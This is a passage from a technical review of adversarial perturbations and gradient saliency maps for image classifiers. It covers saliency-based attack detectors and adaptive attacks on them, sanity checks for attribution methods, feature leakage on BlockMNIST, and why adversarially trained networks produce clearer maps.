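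*Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott, Law and Russell, 2019) discusses two reasons why small changes to an image can greatly change a classifier's output. The familiar one is that many tiny contributions add up. The other is that each layer of a network multiplies the changes it receives, so a small change in a well-chosen direction can grow exponentially with depth. An attacker can therefore get a large effect by changing pixels that have no meaningful connection with the object.

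To test the role of amplification, they searched for perturbed images x′ that minimise

(m(x′) − T)² + λ′ Σ ‖Cₗ(x′) − Cₗ(x)‖² + λ‖x′ − x‖²

Here m is the margin over the strongest rival class and Cₗ is the output of layer l. The first term pushes the margin to a negative target, T = −2, so that the label changes. The middle term, a perceptual loss, penalises changes inside the network, so the search can't rely on changes that grow from layer to layer. The last term keeps the perturbation small.

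With this penalty, the perturbations gathered on the object, and they became more compact as the penalty covered more layers. Elliott and colleagues turned each perturbation into a saliency map by averaging the squared change over the colour channels at each pixel, with or without blurring. They then scored the maps in standard tests:

| Test | Without the penalty | With the penalty | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
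| Error in locating the object (lower is better) | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Class score as the brightest pixels turn grey (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Class score as the brightest pixels replace blurred ones (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Brightest point lies on the object | 81.2% | 85.1% | 86.6% |

The penalty helped in every test, although the layers to penalise were chosen using half of the images in the first test. Even without the penalty, the perturbations, once blurred, located objects about as accurately as Grad-CAM, so an ordinary ℓ2 perturbation is already stronger on the object than elsewhere.

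The penalised map can miss weaknesses because a real attacker doesn't have to limit changes inside the network, and may alter the background pixels that the penalty suppresses. Restricting amplification made the perturbations easier to interpret, but the altered images still looked unchanged to people and the vulnerability remained. Elliott and colleagues conclude that both reasons are partly right.

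### Perturbations that resemble the target class

A perturbation made for one image usually looks like noise. In *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues suspected that this was because the perturbation depends on the peculiarities of that image, so they looked for a single perturbation that would push many different images towards the same class.

The method uses 256 random ImageNet photographs. At each step, it averages the gradients for a small batch, giving extra weight to one "seed" image, and moves the shared perturbation in the resulting direction. It keeps the perturbation's ℓ2 length to at most 10, which would be about 7/255 per value if spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image. Every so often, it amplifies the areas of the perturbation that most activate the network's later layers and removes the rest.

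Perturbations for "nail" and "centipede" contained shapes that people could associate with those objects, even though the networks had no adversarial training. The effect appeared in VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2. Averaging over images keeps the parts of the gradient that the images share, just as SmoothGrad's averaging keeps the parts shared by noisy copies of one image.

This is good evidence that an ordinary classifier's gradients contain class features that people can recognise. It doesn't show that attacks on single images succeed because of those features, since averaging removes whatever is specific to one image, which an attacker can also use. Jalwana and colleagues also chose a required success rate that made the patterns clear, and the repeated filtering favours compact shapes.

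The choice of images affects where the patterns appear. Covering the same 64 by 64 area of every photograph with a uniform patch caused centipede features to form in or near that area. The perturbation therefore shows what the network associates with a class, but not which part of a particular photograph is weak. Conversely, Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021) argue in a longer account of the work, *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, that a perturbation computed for one image is a poor guide to the classifier as a whole.

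### Turning the map into a detector

If attacks change saliency maps, a program might use the maps to recognise attacked images. It would have to find something unusual in the attacked image and its map alone, because it never receives the clean image for comparison.

Yap, Xu and Prabhu, in *On Detecting Adversarial Inputs with Entropy of Saliency Maps*, summarized each map by its entropy, which is low when a few values dominate the map and high when the values are more even. For SqueezeNet, a small ImageNet network, average entropy was 15.27 for clean images and between 15.46 and 15.51 for attacked ones. The maximum for a 224 by 224 map is 15.61. The paper gives no detection rate, and the averages don't show how much the two groups overlap. Entropy also doesn't depend on where the bright pixels are, so it can't confirm the researchers' impression that attacks scatter them across the image.

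A second approach is to train a detector on examples. In *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) trained another network to separate clean images from attacked ones, using each image and its gradient map as input. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 91% to 98% of attacked images, depending on the attack, and wrongly flagged 2% to 9% of clean ones. On ten ImageNet classes, it caught 84% to 94% and wrongly flagged 7% to 11%.

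The detector was much less accurate on perturbations smaller than those it had trained on. After training on the largest fast-gradient perturbations of CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy on the smallest was 58%, not much better than guessing. When it trained on the smallest and was tested on the largest, accuracy was 91%. The detector had probably learned to recognise strong perturbations more than anything common to all adversarial images.

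Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map*, avoided training a detector. They blended an image's Grad-CAM map into the image and classified it again. If the label changed, they flagged the image as adversarial. They also tried removing the image's average brightness first. A selection of their ImageNet results separates the two effects:

| Network | Change to the image | Clean images flagged | Fast gradient sign images flagged | Carlini–Wagner images flagged |
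|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 10% map | 5.2% | 18.4% | 30.4% |
| VGG16 | 50% map | 30.5% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| VGG16 | Brightness only | 6.3% | 82.8% | 63.8% |
| VGG16 | Brightness and 10% map | 6.3% | 82.8% | 69.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 50% map | 76.3% | 83.3% | 77.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Brightness only | 7.4% | 88.2% | 68.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Brightness and 10% map | 6.4% | 89.2% | 72.8% |

On ResNet-50, the 50% map flagged Carlini–Wagner images hardly more often than clean ones. The brightness change accounted for most of the detection, and adding the map raised detection by at most six percentage points. The detector's results are therefore stronger evidence that adversarial labels are fragile than that saliency maps reveal attacks.

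*Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks* (Saito and Wang, 2020) reports higher detection accuracy, 99.81% for untargeted attacks and 99.87% for targeted ones, using explanations of the model's predictions. These results are compatible with Gu and Tresp's finding that the maps look the same, because a trained detector can use faint statistical patterns that a person would miss.

Detectors that use explanations of the network's internal layers can also do well. *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (2019) reports an AUC of about 97% on CIFAR-10 and MNIST for a detector that explains the network's second-to-last layer. The AUC is the chance that a random attacked image gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), a detector that doesn't use pixel maps reached 98.2% against projected gradient descent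 on CIFAR-10, but only 88.0% against the weaker fast gradient sign method.

Chang and colleagues fitted their 2025 detector to clean images only and flagged anything unusual. On CIFAR-10, detection depended heavily on the attack:

| Attack | Attacked images detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, 8/255 | 100% | 1% |
| Projected gradient descent, 8/255 | 93% | 1% |
| Pixel attack, three pixels | 90% | 0.5% |
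| Carlini–Wagner | 66% | 1.5% |
| DeepFool, which seeks a minimal perturbation | 52.5% | 0.5% |

The detector gives a second model, ALBEF, a sentence containing the classifier's label, so for an attacked image it tests whether a wrong description matches the image. Some of its success must come from this mismatch rather than from any change in the attention map. The detector does worse on the smallest perturbations, which suggests that it also responds to visible damage.

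Even with a low false-alarm rate, a detector can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 93% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean images. Out of 100,000 images, it would correctly flag 93 and wrongly flag 999, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real.

### Attackers who know about the detector

All the detection figures so far come from attacks on the classifier alone. An adaptive attacker, who knows about the detector, looks for an image that fools both. The attacker usually does this by adding the detector's suspicion score to the attack's objective, so that each step pushes the image toward a different label and a low score.

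Zhang and colleagues describe two earlier detectors whose accuracy fell from high values to nearly zero under adaptive attacks. Keeping the detector secret did not help much in one case, where attackers trained an imitation of it and succeeded 98% of the time against the real one. Zhang and colleagues' own simplified detector, which used the network's first-layer outputs, also failed against nearly every adaptive attack.

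They argue that adding the saliency map solves the problem because existing adaptive attacks can't be applied to it directly, but they give no results for an attack designed around the map. There is good reason to doubt this argument. To lower the detector's score through the map, an attacker needs to know how the map changes with the pixels. In a ReLU network, the gradient of a logit is constant within each linear piece, so this rate of change is zero almost everywhere. The map therefore gives the attack no guidance, which is gradient masking again, this time in the detector.

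Researchers can get around such obstacles by computing the attack's gradients through a smooth approximation of the blocking step. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) includes a test of this kind for a detector that uses inconsistencies between layers rather than saliency. Under projected gradient descent at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the classifier and detector together had a robust accuracy of 93.3% to 93.6% at a 5% false-alarm rate. Saliency-based detectors need the same kind of test, with an attack on the classifier and detector together and a stated false-alarm rate.

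Ye and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about one of their other image changes, swapping the red and blue channels, could create adversarial images that survive the swap. They recommend combining the swap with the saliency map, but they did not test an attacker who knows about both. Chang and colleagues consider adaptive attacks on their detector either very unlikely to succeed or likely to require too many resources to be practical. Having to mislead ALBEF as well as the classifier is a real obstacle for an attacker, but they also found that attacks could fool ALBEF itself on other tasks.

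Some detectors have remained effective when their designers tested them against adaptive attacks. *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* (2019) describes an attacker who knew the detection strategy and fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier 99.95% of the time, while the detector kept an AUC of 97.47%. This result depends on the strength of the attack, since a better search might find images that this one missed.

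Work by Elliott and colleagues suggests that an adaptive attacker could make perturbations harder to detect. They changed labels with invisible perturbations that kept the network's intermediate outputs close to those of the clean image. They did not test a detector, but one that looks for disturbances in those layers would have less to detect. An attacker may also be able to control the saliency map itself. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) describes this as a worst case, because the label and the explanation that might have exposed the attack are then both wrong.

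## Whether the highlighted pixels are the ones the classifier uses

Comparing saliency maps before and after an attack is informative only if the maps reflect how the classifier works. There is no correct map to check them against, so researchers change the network's weights or the images and see whether the map or the accuracy responds as expected. Plain gradient maps do badly on several of these tests. But the tests mostly measure whether a map shows the evidence for a label, and a map that fails to show this can still correctly identify which tiny changes to the image change the score.

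### Randomising the weights

A trained network's saliency map should change if the network loses everything it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* because some saliency maps looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines sharp changes in brightness without using the network.

They divided Inception v3 into 17 blocks of layers and replaced the weights in the block nearest the output with random numbers. They then redrew the map and did the same to the next block, until no trained weights were left. At each stage they measured how similar the new map was to the original, for example by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

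Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided-backpropagation maps stayed almost the same throughout. This weakens the studies that relied on guided backpropagation to examine fooled classifiers, because a map that barely changes when the upper layers are lost can't show much about why a label changed.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had been randomized, but the rank correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost immediately. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from a baseline, so the picture can remain visible even when the gradient is random. The same can happen when we multiply a margin gradient by an attacker's perturbation. If the attack changed only a small patch, the map will show that patch whatever the gradient is, and we can learn about the classifier only from the signs and sizes of the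 values inside it.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) found problems with the randomisation test. A map of pure noise, drawn afresh each time, gets an excellent score because it never resembles the previous map. Speckled gradient maps also benefit from this. When the researchers blurred parts of the image and measured the class score, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, the reverse of the randomisation result.

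They also argued that an accurate map should keep some of its pattern when upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't use a pixel, it remains irrelevant whatever the layers above do. In a ResNet-34, the logits before and after they randomised a layer were strongly correlated, because shortcut connections carry the signal around that layer.

The test result also depends on the choice of images. Most ImageNet photographs have one object in the middle, which even a random network's map may highlight. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore put two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network on labels that depended only on the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one, so it now passed the test. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a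 Myth?* (2023) likewise concludes that failing the test does not show that a method ignores the weights in general.

Passing the randomisation test shows only that a plain gradient map depends on the network's weights, not that the bright pixels matter for the label. The map of the randomised network is the exact gradient of that network, so it was bound to differ from the original map unless the two networks happened to have similar gradients.

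### Removing pixels and retraining

A more direct test is to erase the highlighted pixels and see whether accuracy drops. But accuracy may drop just because the network wasn't trained on images with erased pixels. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of each ImageNet image with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the altered images still contained most of the information needed to classify them.

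Their remove-and-retrain test avoids this problem as follows:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image and rank the pixels.
2. Replace a chosen share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

The better the map, the lower the accuracy should be. These are the results after removing 90% of the pixels from Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs, and Food-101, a set of photographs of dishes:

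| Ranking | Accuracy on Birdsnap | Accuracy on Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| Random | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Edge filter | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Plain gradient | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02% | 83.14% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40% | 8.34% |

Removing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on either dataset, as would happen if the map had ranked the least useful pixels highest. This is probably because the ranking ran from the most positive gradient to the most negative. The remaining 10% of pixels therefore had the most negative gradients, which can affect the score as strongly as the most positive ones.

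The opposite experiment supports this. When Hooker and colleagues kept only the top tenth of pixels in the SmoothGrad ranking on Birdsnap, accuracy was 64.64%, almost the same as with the bottom tenth, while a random tenth gave about 38%. Both ends of the ranking were therefore informative. Squaring a single gradient before ranking, which removes the sign, was also enough to improve its ranking from worse than random to slightly better.

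Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) call this problem the "Sign issue" in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*. They explain that when the map is for a probability, a pixel on the object itself can get a negative value, because it may raise the correct class's logit but raise the rivals' logits more, which lowers the correct class's probability. An attacker would want to brighten such a pixel, so discarding negative values would hide a useful target. Cai and colleagues suggest ranking pixels by absolute value, or keeping the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them. When they removed 90% of the pixels by the absolute value of integrated gradients, accuracy was 6% lower than after random removal.

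The sign does not explain all of SmoothGrad-Squared's success, because squaring without averaging helped only slightly. Hooker and colleagues noticed that using the squared maps to choose pixels removed whole objects, while using the other maps removed pixels scattered across the image. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so a scattered tenth of a photograph still gives a rough version of the whole, but nothing is left of an object that has been cut out. Some of the advantage may therefore come from clumping the removed pixels together. There could also be an error in the other direction, because, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* points out, the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues.

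The biggest limitation for our purpose is that retraining produces a different classifier, with its own weaknesses. The test measures how much a new network could learn about the label from the removed pixels. A pixel that is useless to the new network could still be a good one to change when attacking the original classifier.

### Comparing the top and bottom of the ranking

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, ranked pixel values by the absolute size of the gradient, which avoids the sign problem. They made two copies of each dataset. One kept only the top k% of values in each image and set the rest to zero, and the other kept only the bottom k%. They trained new networks on each copy and took the difference in accuracy, which they call DiffROAR:

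DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

A positive result means that large gradients mark the more informative pixels. A random ranking gives zero on average.

For ordinary ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, DiffROAR was negative whenever k was below about 40%, meaning that new networks learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest. Other designs did little better at k = 20%, where DiffROAR was about −5 percentage points for DenseNet-121, 2 for Inception v3 and 1 for VGG11. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 6/255 raised DiffROAR to about 15 points.

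One exception was a small fully connected network, trained on photographs of house numbers without adversarial training, which had a positive DiffROAR at every level. Like remove-and-retrain, the test assumes that a new network learns to use the same features as the old one, which nobody can confirm on photographs.

### A dataset with a known answer

To avoid that assumption, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew which pixels mattered. Each image has two 28-by-28-pixel blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other contains a square with two diagonals, which is the same for both labels and so gives no information about the label. Each block is equally likely to be on top, whatever the label.

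Networks trained on these images got 99.99% of test images right. Setting the uninformative block to zero left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks were relying on the digit. But the gradient maps of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues suspected that this happened because the digit's position varied between images. In other training images, the digit appeared where this image had the square, so the network had to respond to digits in both places. They call the effect feature leakage, meaning that the map of one image also highlights places where other images have informative features. To test this, they trained new networks on images with the digit always on top. The maps of ordinary networks then highlighted only the digit.

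SmoothGrad also highlighted the uninformative block, at noise levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, as did integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Even occlusion, which covers parts of the image instead of using gradients, highlighted it. Averaging over noisy copies of an image only removes what varies between them, so it may not remove the network's sensitivity to a digit in that block, which can be the same in every copy.

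### Why the gradient leaks

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage occurs in a simplified version of the dataset. An image has d blocks, and its label y is +1 or −1. The signal is a fixed pattern u multiplied by y, and it appears in only one block, chosen at random from the first half. Every block also contains a little random noise.

The theorem concerns a network with one layer of infinitely many ReLUs. Chizat and Bach showed earlier that if training such a network converges, it reaches a classifier that maximizes the lowest correct-label score over all images, for weights of a fixed total size. Shah and colleagues prove that at least one such classifier has a loss gradient with the same nonzero length in every block of the first half and zero length in the second half. This gradient therefore separates blocks that sometimes contain the signal from blocks that never do, but it does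 not show which block contains the signal in a given image.

A small case shows why. Let d be 10, let each block be a single number, and leave out the noise. One image with label +1 has these first five numbers:

(0, 0, 1, 0, 0)

In this case, the classifier in the proof computes a multiple of the sum of the five numbers, as long as the sum lies between −1 and 1. It is always right, because the sum is 1 for one label and −1 for the other. The gradient is the same at all five positions, so a map highlights all of them, including the four that contain nothing.

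Suppose an attacker can change every number by up to ε. Lowering all five by 0.2 brings the sum to zero, and lowering them any further gives the wrong label. Four fifths of the reduction comes from the four empty positions. An attacker who could change only the third number would have to lower it by 1 to bring the sum to zero. The map describes the attack on all five numbers exactly, even though it is badly wrong about which numbers are evidence for the label.

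We can compare this with a classifier that ignores the part of each number between −0.5 and 0.5 and adds up what is left:

| Classifier | Positions highlighted | ℓ∞ distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Adds all five numbers | All five | 0.2 |
| Adds only what lies beyond ±0.5 | Third only | 0.5 |

Both classifiers label every clean image correctly. The second has the better map because small changes at the empty positions have no effect on that classifier's output. Shah and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained networks on this dataset. The ordinary network gave equal weight to all five positions, while a network that resisted ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.35 highlighted only the occupied one. The resistant network can't have been adding up the five numbers, because a classifier that does so fails against perturbations larger than 0.2. Shah and colleagues conjecture but do not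 prove which classifier adversarial training reaches.

### Wrong about evidence, right about sensitivity

In BlockMNIST, the gradient is large in the uninformative block, but erasing that block hardly ever changes the prediction. To first order, the effects of erasing its pixels can cancel, as those of random noise do, whereas an attacker chooses each change so that the effects add up. A block whose original contents don't affect the prediction can therefore still be a good place for a perturbation.

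Shah and colleagues did not try an attack confined to the uninformative block, so it is unclear how good a place the block is to attack. Only an attack on the original network, without retraining, can show whether the gradient in that block stays accurate for perturbations as large as the budget allows.

By the same reasoning, a speckled map may accurately reflect a fragile classifier. Shah and colleagues point out that if a classifier is unstable, any accurate explanation of it must be unstable too. For images, where nearby pixels tend to be similar, Mehrpanah and colleagues give a theorem linking fine speckle in the gradient to sharp changes in the network's output.

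This affects how we should read recent comparisons of saliency methods. *Playing the network backward* (2026) scores several methods on how well they locate the object, how quickly the class score falls when the top-ranked pixels are altered, and how much the map changes when the image changes slightly:

| Method | Locating the object (higher is better) | Altering top-ranked pixels (lower is better) | Average change in the map (lower is better) |
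|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.556 | 5.91 | 1.07 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.789 | 5.17 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.635 | 5.83 | 0.95 |

SmoothGrad does best on all three scores. But the first score assumes that the right map lies on the object, and the five-number example shows that this is false for sensitivity. The third penalises the plain gradient for changing quickly, although an accurate map of a fragile classifier has to change quickly. The second score is harder to dismiss because it is based on the classifier's response. But altering a pixel in such a test is usually a large change, which can favour a smoothed gradient, as it did in the rippled one-pixel example.

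### How people read the maps

The most serious objection to this defence of gradients is that people who see a bright region in a saliency map conclude that the classifier relied on it, rather than reading the map as a list of tiny changes. Shah and colleagues say that a user would easily take the highlighted square in BlockMNIST to be important for the prediction. That user might then try to remove a dependence on squares that the network doesn't have.

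Some evidence suggests that saliency maps help people less than we might expect. Shah and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which explanations did not make people more accurate at a classification task, and a study in which participants failed to identify defective models from the models' saliency maps and relied mainly on their predictions. Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, because a map that traces an object's edges looks like a good explanation even if it has little to do with the network.

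Switching to a different attribution method doesn't settle which pixels the classifier uses. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that a map has meaning only relative to its mathematical assumptions, and that authors should state those assumptions. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes gradient saliency as starting from local sensitivity, and argues that to find out what a model relies on, one must alter the image or search for the subset of pixels that matters.

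The objection is a good reason not to present a gradient map as an explanation of a label, and a caption may not be enough to stop readers from taking it as one. It is not a reason to avoid using the gradient to look for weaknesses. For that purpose, a map that correctly shows the evidence the classifier uses can mislead just as badly. In the five-number example, such a map would highlight only the third position. Most of the attack passes through the other four, which a reviewer who protected only the highlighted position would leave open.

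## Why robust classifiers have clearer saliency maps

On BlockMNIST, adversarial training alone made the gradient map highlight only the digit. For ordinary photographs, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues reported in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that structures in the photograph reappear in the map of an adversarially trained network. Etmann and colleagues note that the paper called this an "unexpected benefit", since adversarial training does not reward readable maps.

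If clear maps reliably indicated robustness, an auditor could inspect a few maps instead of running compute-intensive attacks. Whether that would work depends on why robust classifiers have clear maps, and researchers have proposed several explanations.

### Contours instead of speckle

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained eleven ResNet-18 networks on each of three image datasets, using adversarial training with various attacks and budgets for nine of the eleven. The SmoothGrad maps of the adversarially trained networks had far fewer bright pixels, mostly along the contours of objects. The maps of ordinary networks stayed speckled even after averaging across 100 noisy copies of each image.

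Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images, and any less accurate network might have simpler maps. So Zhang and Zhu included an ordinary network they had deliberately underfitted, to bring its clean accuracy close to that of the adversarially trained ones. They tested all the networks on photographs repainted in another picture's style, which destroys texture but mostly preserves shape. The table gives some of the results on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The last column counts only images that the network had labelled correctly before they were repainted.

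| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on repainted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72% | 0.01% | 7.3% |
| Ordinary, underfitted | 60% | 0.01% | 7.2% |
| Projected gradient descent, largest ℓ∞ budget | 54% | 14.25% | 18.8% |
| Projected gradient descent, smallest ℓ∞ budget | 69% | 0.18% | 18.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method, larger budget | 66% | 0.01% | 15.1% |
| Fast gradient sign method, smaller budget | 63% | 0.13% | 20.2% |

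The underfitted network did no better than the ordinary one, so low accuracy does not explain the difference. Zhang and Zhu conclude that adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape and less on texture, and that this partly explains their robustness.

The last three rows of the table weaken the second half of that conclusion. Those networks resisted almost no attacks, yet their accuracy on repainted images was two to three times that of the ordinary network. Training on perturbed images can evidently change which features a network uses without making it robust. The gain was also smaller on Caltech-256, another collection of object photographs, where accuracy on repainted images rose from 16.8% to between 19.8% and 22.5%.

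### Alignment between an image and its map

Etmann and colleagues proposed a measure of how closely a map resembles its image. If g is the gradient of the predicted class's logit at the image x, the alignment is

α(x) = |x·g| / ‖g‖₂ = ‖x‖₂ · |cos θ|

where x·g is the sum of each pixel value times its gradient and θ is the angle between the image and the gradient. Alignment is largest when the gradient is proportional to the image.

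If a linear classifier chooses between two labels by the sign of x·w, its gradient is w at every image, and the ℓ2 distance from x to the decision boundary is |x·w| / ‖w‖₂. This distance equals the alignment, so for such a classifier, an image is always harder to attack when its map resembles it more closely.

The equality fails as soon as the classifier adds a constant b to its score. The distance becomes |x·w + b| / ‖w‖₂, but the gradient and the alignment stay the same. Here are four classifiers applied to a two-pixel image with values (0.6, 0.8):

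| Weights | Constant | Alignment | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (12, −5) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (3, 4) | −4 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| (12, −5) | 3 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

With constants of −4 and 3, the classifier whose map matches the image perfectly is the easier one to attack.

Most layers of a neural network also contain such constants, called biases. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every pixel value doubles every logit. Any function with this property equals the sum of each pixel value times the function's derivative with respect to that pixel, so the margin m equals x·∇m. The linearised distance to the nearest rival class therefore equals the alignment computed from the margin gradient, even though the network is not linear.

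In a network with biases, the margin also includes a remainder β, the sum of each bias times the margin's derivative with respect to it. Etmann and colleagues prove that

linearised distance ≤ |x·∇m| / ‖∇m‖₂ + |β| / ‖∇m‖₂

Most saliency maps use the gradient of a single logit instead of the margin gradient, which adds another error term. This term depends on the angle between the two gradients and can be as large as twice the length of the image vector.

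This inequality gives only an upper bound on the distance. Poor alignment with a small bias term means that, to first order, a wrong label is close by, but good alignment doesn't guarantee that wrong labels are far away, as the third row of the table shows. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives a similar upper bound, the image's ℓ2 length plus a bias term. The length appears because turning an image completely black makes every logit of a bias-free network zero, so all the classes tie.

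### Alignment on ImageNet and MNIST

To test how much of this holds for trained networks, Etmann and colleagues penalized large gradients during training to produce networks of varying robustness. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 on ImageNet at seven penalty strengths and trained 16 smaller networks on MNIST. For each network, they used three attacks to search for the nearest adversarial version of each of 1,000 images.

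On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median distance to the adversarial images, whichever attack was used. On MNIST it also rose at first, but levelled off once the median linearised distance reached about 2.4. Up to that point, x·∇m made up nearly all of the margin. In the most robust networks, its share fell below half, and the rest came from the biases, which are constants that do not appear in a gradient map.

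The ImageNet networks showed the opposite trend, with the share of the upper limit that came from the alignment growing from less than 0.55 to almost 0.85 as robustness increased. Etmann and colleagues suggest that the penalty made these highly non-linear networks more linear, whereas the shallow MNIST networks were nearly linear to begin with.

For someone reading a single map, the correlation across individual images matters more than the medians. On MNIST, images with higher alignment were also further from the boundary, but on ImageNet, alignment and distance had no visible correlation in any of the networks. Median alignment and median distance could still rise together because x·g, divided by the length of g, was positive about as often as it was negative. Alignment ignores the sign, so its median measures how widely these values spread around zero. Robust networks had a wider spread,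 but where an image fell within it did not indicate how hard that image was to attack. A clear map of one photograph is therefore poor evidence that the photograph is hard to attack, even if robust networks typically produce clear maps.

Alignment also misses some of what people mean by a clear map. A black pixel has the value zero, so it adds nothing to x·g however bright the map is there. It is common to subtract the average colour from every image before training, which changes the alignment without changing what people see. Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability.

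### The direction of the nearest boundary

A second explanation compares the gradient with the decision boundary instead of with the image. In a piecewise-linear network, the margin gradient at an image is perpendicular to the flat surface where the margin would be zero if the current linear piece extended indefinitely. The real boundary may lie in another piece and have a different orientation. In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) argue that the gradient is closer to perpendicular to the real boundary in robust networks, where it changes less from place to place. "Normal" in the title means perpendicular.

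If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, the gradient at the image differs from the gradient at the nearest point on the decision boundary by at most λ times the distance between them. Adversarial training tends to reduce λ, but it also moves the boundary further away, so the bound gets tighter only if λ falls by a larger factor than the distance grows.

To test the idea, they used several attacks to find a nearby adversarial version of each image and compared the gradients at the two points. On ImageNet, the ℓ2 difference between the gradients averaged 8.48 for an ordinary ResNet-50, 1.61 for one trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and 0.41 for one trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. However, robust networks also have smaller gradients. If every gradient shrank to a tenth of its size, this difference would also shrink to a tenth, even if the angle between the gradients stayed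 the same. Their main text describes no correction for gradient size, so smaller gradients may account for part of the drop.

Another of their experiments is more informative. They measured what share of each map fell inside a box drawn around the object:

| Map | Ordinary network | Network trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the image | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Gradient at the nearest boundary point | 0.47 | 0.60 |
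| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients from a black image | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients from the boundary point | 0.54 | 0.74 |

Taking the gradient at the right boundary made no difference to the share inside the box. It should have improved the maps if ordinary ones were unclear because they point towards the wrong boundary. Adversarial training raised the share equally for both gradients, which suggests that it changes what the boundary depends on. Wang and colleagues take the result as a sign that one piece of boundary is not enough to explain a label, and recommend averaging gradients along the line from the boundary point to the image. That average is the pixel-by-pixel decomposition of an attack described earlier, except that its sign is different and it uses one logit instead of the margin.

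They also prove that, for single-layer networks, smoothing a classifier with more noise brings its gradient at an image closer to its gradient at the boundary. They therefore suggest using SmoothGrad on an ordinary network, which takes less computation than finding the boundary. But both gradients in the proof belong to the smoothed classifier, whose boundary may be oriented differently from the original network's.

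### Why ℓ∞ training makes maps sparse

A saliency map can resemble the photograph without being sparse, and the two properties may have different causes. Suppose a linear classifier must give an image with pixel values (1, 0.8) a score of 1. Many pairs of weights do this. The pair with the smallest ℓ2 norm is (0.61, 0.49), which is proportional to the image and therefore has the highest possible alignment. The pair with the smallest ℓ1 norm is (1, 0), which leaves the second pixel dark in the map.

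An ℓ∞ attack can change this classifier's score by up to ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights, so training against such attacks favours weights like (1, 0). Training against ℓ2 attacks favours weights like (0.61, 0.49).

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) extended this reasoning to non-linear classifiers in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. They studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs that choose between two labels, and a training objective with three parts: the ordinary loss, the average amount by which an attack within the budget can push the score towards the wrong label, and weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

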